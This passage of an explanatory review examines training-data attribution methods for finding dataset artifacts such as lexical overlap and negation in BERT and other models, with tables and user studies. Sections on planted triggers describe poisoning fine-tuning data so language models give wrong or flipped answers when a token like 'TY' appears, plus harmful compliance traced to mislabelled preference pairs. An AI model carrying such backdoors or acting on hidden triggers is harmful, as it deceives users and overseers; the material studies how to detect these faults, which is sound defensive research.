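The accuracy drop is better evidence than the list because it covers a whole group of items and compares two models. It would be stronger with the same figure for entailment items without negation, since the augmented model may have become worse at entailment in general. The two frequencies are harder to interpret because Rajani and colleagues do not state what they are percentages of, and a word that becomes more common under every label equally is not an artifact. The share of pairs with "not" that are contradictions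 would be more useful. Negation was already a cue for contradiction in SNLI, so the augmentation probably strengthened an existing artifact.

### A correct answer with suspicious support

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, with neutral and contradiction merged into non-entailment, and used influence functions to explain its predictions on 30 HANS items. In one item, BERT correctly predicted that the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager".

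The training pairs that most supported this prediction were unrelated to managers or the passive voice. In one, premise and hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun". Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". One of the strongest opposing examples had a premise about a coalition that raises awareness of personal finance and retirement planning. Its hypothesis rearranged the premise's words into the false claim that finance and planning are themselves the initiatives. Han and colleagues note that both the supporting and opposing examples have high lexical overlap, and conclude that the model might be relying on overlap without having learned how active and passive sentences correspond. The overlap in the opposing examples fits this reading, because training on a high-overlap pair labelled non-entailment makes a model less likely to predict entailment from overlap.

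The overlap varies more than this summary suggests. Only two of the four words in "Inward caps on price" occur in its premise. Some of the examples reverse the order of phrases between premise and hypothesis, as the passive does, so the model may also have learned something about word order.

Han and colleagues describe a cue's presence among the influential examples as "necessary" but not "sufficient" for concluding that the model exploited the cue. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because training pairs that taught the model a cue can rank low in influence once the model fits them almost perfectly.

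Han and colleagues' experiments also show the limits of word importance as a cross-check. They scored words with a gradient-based method instead of LIME, deleted one word from each input, and counted how many of the top 0.1% of influential examples stayed in the list. For film reviews, deleting the word that most supported the prediction changed the list most, as expected, and 65% of the examples stayed. For NLI, 46% stayed after deleting the most supportive word, but only 33% stayed after deleting the word that most opposed the prediction. They conclude that the two kinds of explanation agree for sentiment but not for NLI. For NLI, agreement between the list and the word scores is therefore informative, but disagreement does not show that the list is wrong, especially if the suspected cue is a pattern, such as overlap, that does not depend on any single word.

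### Base rates and comparison lists

The examples in a short list can share a feature by chance. Suppose a feature occurs in half of all training examples. Four randomly chosen examples all have it with probability 1/16, or about 6%. But if the reader would accept any of 20 such features, and the features are independent, all four examples will share at least one in 72% of lists. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which often mention what people are wearing, so a shared colour word could easily be a coincidence.

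The neighbours' shared label is weaker evidence of what caused a wrong prediction than it seems, because fine-tuning arranges the representations by label. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) notes that the labels of very close neighbours strongly indicate what the model will predict. If BERT predicts contradiction, most of the neighbours will probably be contradictions whatever caused the prediction.

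The neighbour lists in Rajani and colleagues' paper can easily mislead a reader. Before augmentation, two of the neutral neighbours of the night-out item mention black clothes, so colours did not occur only near contradictions. After augmentation, all four neighbours of the jumping item have a negated hypothesis and are labelled entailment. A reader who saw only this list might conclude that the augmented data taught BERT to associate negation with entailment, the opposite of what the night-out list suggests.

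To test a suspected cue, an investigator should first define it precisely enough for a program to count, then retrieve neighbours for many errors and calculate how often the cue occurs among them. That rate needs at least two comparisons:

- The base rate is the share of training examples with the same label that contain the cue. If 60% of the neighbours labelled contradiction mention a colour, but so do 58% of all contradictions in the training set, there is nothing to explain.
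- The rate among neighbours of correct predictions shows whether the cue has anything to do with the errors. This comparison should use correct predictions of the same label.

Even when the rates in the second comparison are similar, the model may be using the cue for both correct and wrong predictions, as in the passive-voice case. The investigator can test this by removing the cue from the input, as Ravuru and Srivastava do. Neither paper reports comparing the three lists above with neighbours of correct predictions, although Han and colleagues did measure overlap across their training set.

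Chan and colleagues built a partial version of such a comparison into a dashboard for SNLI. It starts from an item that is hard for a RoBERTa model and shows its nearest neighbours with a different label next to those with the same label. In one item, a man is wearing "only red pants", which contradicts the hypothesis that he has a black shirt on, but the model answered neutral. Chan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat any extra detail in a hypothesis as a sign of neutral. They found this and other patterns while using the dashboard themselves and did not test them against base rates. The dashboard also exposed inconsistent labels, such as the unrelated hypothesis "a bird was on rocks", which is labelled once as a contradiction and once as an entailment.

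A stricter control is a second model known not to use the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on data in which one class carried an added cue, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, and compared them with normal classifiers. When the input contained the cue, influence functions ranked more training images containing the cue near the top for the model that relied on it than for the normal model. When the input lacked the cue, a statistical test detected no difference between the two models' rankings. That test compared only the classes of the top images, so it could have missed a pattern visible in the images themselves. But participants in the accompanying study who saw influential images also did not reject the faulty model, even when the researchers had told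 them about possible cues.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the investigator has to know the cue in advance and choose inputs that contain it. Starting from errors eases this requirement, because if a cue caused a wrong prediction, the input will normally contain that cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues instead that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues.

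The investigator also chooses the retrieval method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports a desired claim and ignore negative results from the others, and that using a single type of method may give an incomplete picture.

### The same procedure on large language models

Nearest-neighbour retrieval also works on much larger models, at least for finding planted examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a few harmful ones. To compare examples, they combined the model's representation of the prompt with a gradient that indicates how this representation should change to produce the answer. More than 99% of the examples ranked in the top ten were harmful, compared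 with at most 3.5% for standard influence functions. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so nobody had to recognise an unfamiliar pattern.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is closer to the cases above because nobody had planted the fault. The open model OLMo 2 7B had undergone preference training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Afterwards it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a format instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the change in the model's internal activations over 150 such prompts and ranked the training pairs by their similarity to this average. In the top five pairs, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

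Many of these requests were for crude comic fiction. The five lowest-ranked pairs, which Goodfire also published, include several sexual or insulting requests too, but with the refusal as the preferred answer. The difference therefore lay in which answer was labelled as preferred, not in how crude the request was. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the two answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%, which Goodfire takes as a sign that many of the preference labels were wrong.

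Averaging over many prompts also makes the result depend less on the quirks of one input. A language model can now read the examples and describe the patterns. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested two versions of this. In the first, GPT-4o saw only the questions a model had answered wrongly and described what they shared. In the second, it contrasted them with questions the model had answered correctly. The second version also makes a comparison with correct predictions, but it compares the test items instead of their neighbours.

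In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe cases where the training examples that looked responsible for a model's behaviour did not explain it. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to trace several of the model's behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", so these looked like the obvious source. But whichever attribution method they used to rank the documents, removing the top 10% did not make the model use the phrase less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce its use of bold text either. Of the behaviours they studied, only refusing harmful requests changed clearly when they removed top-ranked examples. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the others in an earlier stage of training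 and that fine-tuning only brought them out. A list drawn only from the fine-tuning data cannot contain the source of such a behaviour. The same limitation applies to BERT, which was also pretrained on other text.

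## Tests with a known artifact: does retrieval bring up examples that carry it?

Lexical overlap is a convenient cue for testing retrieval because it misleads models trained on MNLI and a program can compute it for every training pair. If retrieval works, the training examples it returns for a HANS item should have more overlap than training examples usually do. Two studies measured this with BERT, in 2020 and 2021, and their results for plain influence functions seem to conflict.

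### Overlap at both ends of the influence ranking

Han and colleagues used the same model as in the passive-voice example, a BERT fine-tuned on 10,000 MNLI pairs with two labels. For each test item they computed the influence of all 10,000 pairs on the model's prediction, then rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pairs with positive scores support the prediction and pairs with negative scores oppose it. They plotted each pair's overlap *o* against its score *s* and fitted the curve

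*o* = *a* + *bs* + *cs*²

The measure is the quadratic coefficient *c*. If *c* is positive, the curve is U-shaped, and overlap is higher among pairs with strong influence in either direction than among pairs with almost none. For an irrelevant feature, *c* should be about zero.

Both ends of the score range matter because high-overlap pairs can fall at either one. If BERT predicts entailment because of shared words, high-overlap pairs labelled entailment get positive scores and those labelled non-entailment get negative ones. A straight-line fit could miss this pattern because the high overlap at one end would cancel out the high overlap at the other.

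On 30 HANS items, *c* averaged +3.28 × 10⁻³ where BERT predicted entailment and +3.30 × 10⁻³ where it predicted non-entailment, compared with +0.65 × 10⁻³ on 50 ordinary MNLI items. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, the effect on HANS is small except among the most extreme scores, because a coefficient of 3.3 × 10⁻³ adds about 0.03 to a pair's expected overlap at three standard deviations from the mean and 0.33 at ten.

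Han and colleagues take the near-equal values for the two predictions as a sign that BERT still detects the overlap when it predicts non-entailment. For example, BERT wrongly predicted non-entailment for "Since the author introduced the actors, the senators called the tourists" and "The senators called the tourists", and *c* was still +3.59 × 10⁻³. But *c* does not reflect the direction of influence. With two labels, computing influence for the opposite label flips the sign of every *s*, which leaves *s*² and therefore *c* unchanged. The coefficient can show that high-overlap pairs mattered to a prediction, but not which label they supported on balance.

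The lower value for ordinary items also has two possible explanations. Han and colleagues conclude that BERT relies less on overlap for those items. However, every word of a HANS hypothesis occurs in its premise, which is unusual in MNLI, so high-overlap training pairs may resemble HANS items more than ordinary ones in the model's representation. A control model that does not use overlap could distinguish between these explanations, but Han and colleagues compared different inputs to a single model.

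Han and colleagues also tested conflicting cues. They took the HANS items labelled entailment and negated each hypothesis, so that "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor" and the correct label became non-entailment. The coefficient for overlap fell from +3.05 × 10⁻³ to +0.53 × 10⁻³, while the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 × 10⁻³ to +0.27 × 10⁻³. The initial negative value means that training pairs with a negation had mostly been among the least influential. They conclude that the model recognised both cues and that the cues competed.

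The rise for negation is good evidence that the ranking responds to a cue in the input. The fall for overlap is harder to interpret, because the edit also reduced the overlap. All five words of the original hypothesis about the lawyers occur in the premise, but only four of the seven words in the negated version do, so the coefficient might have fallen even if the two cues had not competed.

### Overlap in the ten highest-ranked examples

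Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a simpler measure in 2021 and compared more methods. They also fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs with two labels, sampled 1,000 HANS items and kept those that the model wrongly labelled entailment. For each of these, they retrieved the highest-ranked training pairs and calculated their mean overlap:

| Ranking method | Top 1 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.40 | 0.40 |
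| Sentence-BERT, Euclidean distance | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Euclidean distance | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, cosine | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, dot product | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Influence functions | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Representer points | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Relative influence (RIF) | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Normalisation, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, accounts for most of the difference among the methods that use the fine-tuned model. It raises the top-ten overlap from 0.44 to 0.56 for representations, gradients and influence functions. Including the inverse Hessian doesn't change the overlap, since influence functions score the same as the gradient dot product, and RIF scores the same as the gradient cosine.

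In a second experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used MNLI training pairs as inputs and checked whether each method ranked the pair itself first. Cosine similarity always did and RIF did for 92.5% of the pairs, but plain influence functions almost never did. A few training pairs have such large gradients that, without normalisation, influence functions return them for any input. The overlap in those pairs therefore has little to do with the item under investigation.

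The gradient cosine and cosine similarity both score 0.56, but the two results are not independent. Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed gradients only for the last linear layer, where the gradient dot product is the dot product of the representations multiplied by that of the error vectors. With two labels, an error vector can point in only one of two opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths therefore leaves the cosine of the representations, apart from a small contribution from the layer's constant terms. Its sign is unchanged if the training label matches the label used in the loss and flipped otherwise. Among training pairs with the matching label, the two methods therefore give practically the same ranking.

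Fine-tuning seems to matter as much as normalisation. With all three distance measures, Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, does no better than random selection. A general-purpose encoder is unlikely to group pairs by how many words the premise and hypothesis share, whereas a classifier that uses this overlap to predict the label is more likely to. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fine-tuning on MNLI, because Sentence-BERT also differs from the classifier in other ways.

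The random baseline is probably too easy to beat. Nearest neighbours mostly share the predicted label, and even random MNLI pairs labelled entailment would score above 0.40, because entailment pairs tend to have higher overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report a score for random pairs with the predicted label, so we cannot tell how much of the increase to 0.57 is due to the label. Han and colleagues' measure is less affected, because the entailment label cannot explain high overlap among pairs that oppose an entailment prediction.

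### Why the results for plain influence functions differ

Han and colleagues (2020) found the cue with plain influence functions, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) found hardly more overlap than in random pairs. The 2020 study used gradients from BERT's last four transformer layers and its classification layer, while the 2021 study used only the last linear layer. Of the differences between the studies, this may matter least, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that using the top five layers instead gave very similar rankings. The 2020 study tested 30 items from all of HANS's sub-categories, regardless of BERT's prediction, while the 2021 study tested a larger set that BERT had wrongly labelled entailment.

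The two studies differ most in their measures. Han and colleagues fitted a curve to all 10,000 training pairs, including those that oppose the prediction, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the top ten pairs. A cue can produce a clear trend across thousands of pairs and still go unnoticed by someone who reads only the first ten. If influence scores followed a normal distribution, the top ten of 10,000 would lie about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. At that point, Han and colleagues' curve without its linear term predicts an increase in overlap of about 0.04, the same as the difference between 0.44 and 0.40. This is only a rough check, because influence scores usually have longer tails than a normal distribution, but it suggests that the results are compatible.

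In later work on 1,000 HANS items, Pezeshkpour and colleagues again found that similarity-based retrieval was better at exposing overlap. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, repeated the test on three small generative models, OPT-125m, Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m, again fine-tuned on 10,000 MNLI pairs. They evidently calculated overlap differently, since random pairs had an overlap of 0.16. The top ten examples by gradient dot product had overlaps of 0.21, 0.17 and 0.14 for the three models. A new method that compares which neurons mattered for each example reached 0.23 on Pythia but only the random level on the other two.

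Repeated examples were a bigger problem than in BERT. For BLOOM, only 30 different training pairs filled the top-ten lists of all the MNLI test items, whether Yu and colleagues used influence functions or the gradient dot product. They did not test RIF, the gradient cosine or nearest neighbours by representation, which had done best in 2021. Their results therefore confirm that unnormalised gradients work poorly, but don't show whether the better methods also work well on these models.

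### Planted triggers in larger language models

Nobody knows for certain which examples taught a model a naturally occurring cue, so recent experiments plant one. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues put the meaningless token "TY" in front of 5% of 5,000 ordinary instructions and changed the sentiment of the answers. After fine-tuning on this data, the three models from their test with harmful instructions showed the planted behaviour for more than 99% of new instructions with the trigger.

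Plain influence functions did no better than chance at finding the responsible examples. On average, 0.7% to 5.3% of their top ten examples carried the trigger, depending on the model, compared with 5% for random selection. LESS, which normalises gradients and compares them by cosine, reached 5.6%, 12.1% and 24.2% on the three models. Li and colleagues' own method reached 100% on all three. *Daunce* (2025) reports that its top-ranked examples consistently included poisoned ones for a trigger planted in GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. The method doesn't need access to the models' weights, but the evidence is sampled lists rather than a detection rate.

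In the "TY" experiment, every training example with the trigger was also poisoned, so a method that merely looked for "TY" would have scored 100%. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding harmless examples with the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, the prompt contained both the phrase "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same note but the phrase "Practice Set", and a correct answer. The remaining 4,000 had no note.

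Ranking by similarity of representations selected 21% of the harmless examples with the note, compared with 10% for random selection. Poisoned examples made up 67% of its top 5%, though this share varied widely between training runs. TracIn did much better when it traced the score of the wrong answer instead of the loss on the whole response. Poisoned examples then made up 95% of its top 5%, and it selected only 0.1% of the harmless ones. When the model was retrained without TracIn's top 10%, it gave the planted wrong answer to about 5% of triggered questions instead of 81%.

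### Is the cue's presence sufficient, or even necessary?

The Qwen3 experiment supports Han and colleagues' view that finding a cue among the influential examples is not enough to conclude that the model used it. Many of the retrieved examples shared the input's trigger but had not taught the model the wrong answer. The same mistake would be hard to notice in MNLI, because nobody has marked which high-overlap pairs taught BERT the shortcut and which merely look similar.

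Han and colleagues treat the cue's presence in the retrieved examples as a necessary condition for concluding that a model uses it, which is doubtful. The predictions of Li and colleagues' models almost always followed the "TY" trigger, but plain influence functions did not rank the examples with it near the top. Under Han and colleagues' condition, an investigator using that method would have wrongly concluded that the models did not use the trigger. The HANS errors in 2021 raise much the same problem, if overlap did cause them, because plain influence functions returned pairs with almost ordinary overlap. At most, the condition can be necessary for a method that has already been shown to find the cue.

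Even perfect leave-one-out results could miss a cue that many examples support, such as overlap in MNLI. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the true influence of a coherent group often exceeds the sum of its members' influences.

However, most practical methods do not calculate leave-one-out effects. K and Søgaard (2021) point out in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* that several of these methods give similar examples similar scores, so redundancy alone would not hide the examples that carry a cue. Gradient methods can still miss them, because well-fitted examples have small gradients.

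A small calculation shows how this can make a strong cue harder to find. Suppose a classifier has a single weight *w*, which applies to examples with the cue, and all *N* of these examples have the label entailment. Training minimises their total cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of *w*²/2. If *p* is the probability of entailment that the model gives to an example with the cue, the minimum satisfies

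*N*(1 − *p*) = *w*

With 10 such examples, *w* is about 1.6 and 1 − *p* is about 0.16. With 1,000, *w* rises to about 5.2 and 1 − *p* falls to about 0.005. The model relies on the cue about three times as strongly, but each example's gradient, whose size is 1 − *p*, is about a thirtieth as large. In a real model, a badly fitted example without the cue could easily outrank an example with it. Dividing by the length of the gradient removes the factor 1 − *p*, which may be one reason RIF and the gradient cosine found overlap in BERT when the unnormalised methods did not.

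*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested the effect of repetition with facts rather than artifacts. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented functions, each returning a constant value, and described each function in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. If *N* documents describe a function, recall is the share of them that rank in the top *N*, so chance recall is 2% for every *N*. As *N* grew from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

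The paper traces part of the problem to the same factor, 1 − *p*, which shrinks the gradient of words that the model has learned to predict with confidence. It replaces the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and scores each document by its ten most relevant tokens. In one setting, with 50 documents per function and distractors that imitated the query's wording, the two changes together raised the gradient dot product's recall from 0.01 to 1.00. Documents that carry widely repeated information can therefore be retrievable, even though standard scores may rank them low.

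Some of the examples that teach a model a cue may not contain it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model may fail to learn a trigger from poisoned examples alone but learn it reliably when they are accompanied by clean examples of the same task and format, because the clean examples make clear which feature matters. Low-overlap pairs in MNLI could therefore have helped BERT learn the overlap rule, although anyone counting overlap among the influential examples would take those pairs as evidence against it.

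### Both measures need a named cue

These tests all depend on knowing the artifact in advance. Fitting Han and colleagues' curve and calculating the averages in the table both required a decision to measure overlap. In the experiments with planted triggers, the researchers could score a list only because they knew which examples they had changed. High scores therefore show that a method can retrieve examples with a cue, not that a person would recognise the cue in them. An overlap of 0.57 means that about six words of a ten-word hypothesis occur in the premise, instead of the usual four. A reader who had never heard of lexical overlap could easily miss this in a list of ten pairs.

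Choosing the inputs also requires some knowledge of the artifact. HANS contains only items with complete overlap, so every query contains the cue. In the Qwen3 experiment, no version of the attribution methods did well when the query and the target answer did not match the planted behaviour, and most were close to chance.

*Concept Influence* (2026) argues that querying with a single input biases attribution towards examples with similar words or syntax. This bias would help with a fixed trigger like "TY", but not with overlap, where two pairs can show the same pattern without sharing a word. The paper reduces the bias by replacing the single input with a direction in the model that represents a concept, but someone still has to choose the concept.

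Han and colleagues suggest checking a larger set of suspected artifacts. A program could do this by calculating *c* for thousands of features, which would find cues that no one suspected individually, provided they were among those features. With so many features, some would have a large coefficient by chance, so the strongest candidates would need a further test, such as removing the cue from new inputs and seeing whether the predictions change.

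## Highlighting words in the retrieved examples, and tests with people

A ranked list identifies the training examples that influenced a prediction, but the reader has to guess which of their features mattered. This is hard if the examples are whole film reviews, or if they share only a slightly higher word overlap than usual. Methods such as LIME highlight important words only in the input, so they cannot reveal patterns in the training data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two approaches in training-feature attribution (TFA), which retrieves influential training examples and then highlights the words that account for their influence.

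The opening illustration is a classifier that has wrongly learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of toxic language. It labels the harmless message "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and one of the influential training examples is "shut up!". Someone who sees only the retrieved example will probably attribute the label to the rude words. Highlighting the exclamation mark makes the actual cue much easier to spot.

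### How TFA scores and presents words

TFA first ranks the training examples by their influence on one prediction and keeps those at the top and bottom of the ranking. For each word in a retrieved example, it then calculates how a small change to the word's embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the model) would change the example's influence score. Koh and Liang had already derived this gradient for influence functions, but used it to study attacks on models.

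The gradient for one word is a vector. Pezeshkpour and colleagues average its coordinates into a single score. Averaging keeps the sign and had worked well in earlier research. The average measures the effect of adding the same tiny amount to every coordinate of the word's embedding, not the effect of deleting the word. They also tried integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

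There are three ways to present the results:

- A heatmap shows the retrieved examples with their important words coloured. It suits abstract artifacts, such as lexical overlap, which a reader has to recognise as a pattern.
- A word count takes the top-scoring word from each retrieved example and sorts these words by frequency. It suits granular artifacts, such as single words or punctuation marks.
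- A small classifier learns to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones using only which words they contain. The words with the largest weights are the candidates. This version doesn't need the gradients for single words.

TFA is one part of a four-step procedure for finding artifacts:

1. Assemble a validation set, either from a standard split or by collecting deliberately difficult items.
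2. For each item, highlight the important words in the input, retrieve influential training examples and apply TFA.
3. To find granular artifacts, combine the word rankings from all the items and look for words that turn up unusually often. To find abstract ones, read the heatmaps.
4. Edit the suspected cue in the validation items and check whether the predictions change.

The first three steps only produce candidates. The fourth tests whether the model uses them.

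### Ratings in film reviews and overlap in HANS

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tried the procedure on two known artifacts, using BERT. One was the numerical rating, such as "8/10", that appears in some reviews in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained the model on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with the most extreme contradictory one (1 in a positive review, 10 in a negative one) flipped 38%. The model therefore used the ratings, though most of its predictions stayed the same even when the rating contradicted the review.

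They then counted how often the top five words that each method returned for a review included a number from 1 to 10. For the HANS items that BERT wrongly labelled entailment, they checked whether the top-scoring word in a retrieved MNLI pair appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis. RIF is the normalised influence score, and "distance" means nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.

| Method | Rating in top five words (IMDB) | Top word in both sentences (HANS) |
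|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradients on the input | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients on the input | 78% | – |
| RIF alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| RIF + gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| RIF + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| RIF + small classifier | 48% | – |
| Distance + gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Distance + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Distance + small classifier | 99% | – |

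The best versions of TFA found the rating almost every time, but two versions did worse than integrated gradients on the input alone. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset could not tell from the design of the methods which combination would work. For example, integrated gradients beat plain gradients on the input but did worse inside the retrieved reviews.

The 0% for RIF alone reflects how the words were counted. RIF returns whole reviews, so to get a list of words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave every word in the retrieved reviews the same importance and counted. The most frequent words in any set of reviews are words like "the" and "a", so a rating had almost no chance of reaching the top five. Counting all words is therefore useless, but a person reading the reviews might still notice the ratings.

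Simple statistics on the dataset also did better than the comparison suggests. Pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly each word goes with a label and needs no model, scored 20% because one of its top five words for the whole dataset was a number. The other methods were credited with a success if their list contained even one number, and by that criterion this list succeeds too. Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because TFA also had the advantage of being tested only on reviews that contained the artifact.

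The 99% may have a similar explanation. The nearest reviews mostly share the predicted label and the furthest mostly have the other, so a classifier that separates the two groups may just learn which words distinguish positive from negative reviews in general.

Highlighting words in the input cannot help in the HANS test, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Retrieved MNLI pairs also contain words that the two sentences don't share, so highlighting the shared ones would be informative. With RIF, highlighting raised the success rate only from 32% to about 39%. With distance, the rate reached 72 to 81%, although the 2021 comparison found almost the same overlap in the pairs that the two methods retrieve. The gap therefore probably comes from the highlighting rather than the retrieval. The measure is also lenient, since even "the" counts as a success if it occurs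 in both sentences.

### Looking for new artifacts in tweets and yes/no questions

Earlier research had found that hate-speech detectors give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for possible causes in a dataset of 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They trained BERT on 5,000 of these and examined its errors. When they read the influential training tweets, they noticed a difference between the lists for correct and wrong predictions but could not identify an anomaly.

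The rankings of candidate artifacts left out words from a hate-speech lexicon, because those words are legitimate evidence of toxicity. Highlighting the inputs returned the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&", while TFA returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Each candidate was then tested by replacing it with a mask, a placeholder that hides the word from the model. Masking "white" flipped 33.3% of the predictions, and masking each of the other nine flipped between 5.0% ("trash") and 13.6% ("you"), compared with 1.8% for a random word.

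These flip rates show that the model used the words, but a word is an artifact only if it is also irrelevant to the correct label. "White trash" is an insult, so masking "white" can change what a tweet means, and a different prediction may then be correct. The punctuation marks are more convincing as artifacts, because an exclamation mark or a colon rarely decides whether a tweet is hateful. But a tweet may contain several of them, and masking them all disturbs the text more than masking one random word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also do not report how many tweets contain each word, so the 33.3% could come from very few tweets. None of the candidates is specific to African-American English, so the search did not explain the bias that prompted it.

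The rewriting test by Ravuru and Srivastava is a better check than masking because it removes the cue while a second language model checks that the correct label still applies. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the label. This check matters for sentiment, where words such as "wonderful" predict the label because they express it. Masking such words would also remove some of the sentiment, so a changed prediction would be hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava tested eight features of IMDB reviews that correlated strongly with the label, and removing them by rewriting did not significantly change BERT's predictions.

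The other new case came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The retrieved examples alone suggested a pattern. For the question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question by RIF was whether Thai basil is the same as sweet basil. For each test question containing the word "same", Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained the small classifier to separate the ten most influential examples from the ten least influential. For half of these questions, "same" was among the ten words with the largest weights.

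They then paraphrased every question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways. Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the answer the same, but 10% of predictions flipped. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" reverses the answer, but only 23% of predictions flipped. They conclude that the model may be using the structure of the question in a way that does not correspond to its meaning.

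The second result also fits a simpler explanation. A model that mostly ignored the question and answered from the passage would also keep its answer when the question was reversed. That would be a serious fault, but not reliance on the phrase "the same as". The phrase also isn't associated with one particular answer in BoolQ, so it isn't an artifact by Pezeshkpour and colleagues' own definition, as they acknowledge. The retrieved examples led them to a real weakness in the model, though perhaps not a reliance on this phrase.

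### A study with nine graduate students

In all these cases the researchers interpreted the output of their own method. To find out whether it helps other people, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted three kinds of cue in IMDB reviews:

- They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews.
- They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names, such as Jacob or Emily.
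- They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the rest to "they", "them" and "their".

In the test reviews, the cues occurred with both labels, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each completed three tasks, which used different kinds of cues and different explanation methods. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and had to name the most probable artifacts and the label associated with them. They could also enter their own text and see the model's prediction.

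| Explanation | Cues identified | Correct label for the cue | Texts tried on the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential reviews (RIF) | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the input (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential reviews (RIF + gradients) | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The nine people who saw whole reviews averaged 3.7%, which adds up to a third of one perfect score, so most of them probably found nothing. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most of these participants gave up early. The group spent nearly as many minutes as those who saw highlighted inputs but tried fewer than a third as many texts, presumably because the reviews gave them few ideas to test.

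The advantage of TFA over highlighted inputs is much less certain. Each method had nine participants, so one person finding every cue instead of none would raise the average by 11 percentage points, and the two methods differ by only 15. The study does not report a significance test. Participants also spent longer on the TFA task and tried more texts. TFA may have given them better ideas, but the extra attempts alone could also have helped.

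The set-up favoured any kind of highlighting. Every planted cue was a single word, and the researchers had told participants that artifacts were correlations between sentiment and specific words, so highlighting words was direct help with the task. Film reviews are also long, which puts examples without highlights at a disadvantage, whereas an NLI pair takes a few seconds to read. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would recognise lexical overlap, or any other pattern between two sentences, with or without highlights.

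### Cues that nobody has mentioned

The students knew that there was an artifact to find. Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants assessed an image classifier for dog breeds and said how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one group about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw a heatmap of important pixels, some saw how strongly the prediction depended on certain named concepts, some saw the most influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

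| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

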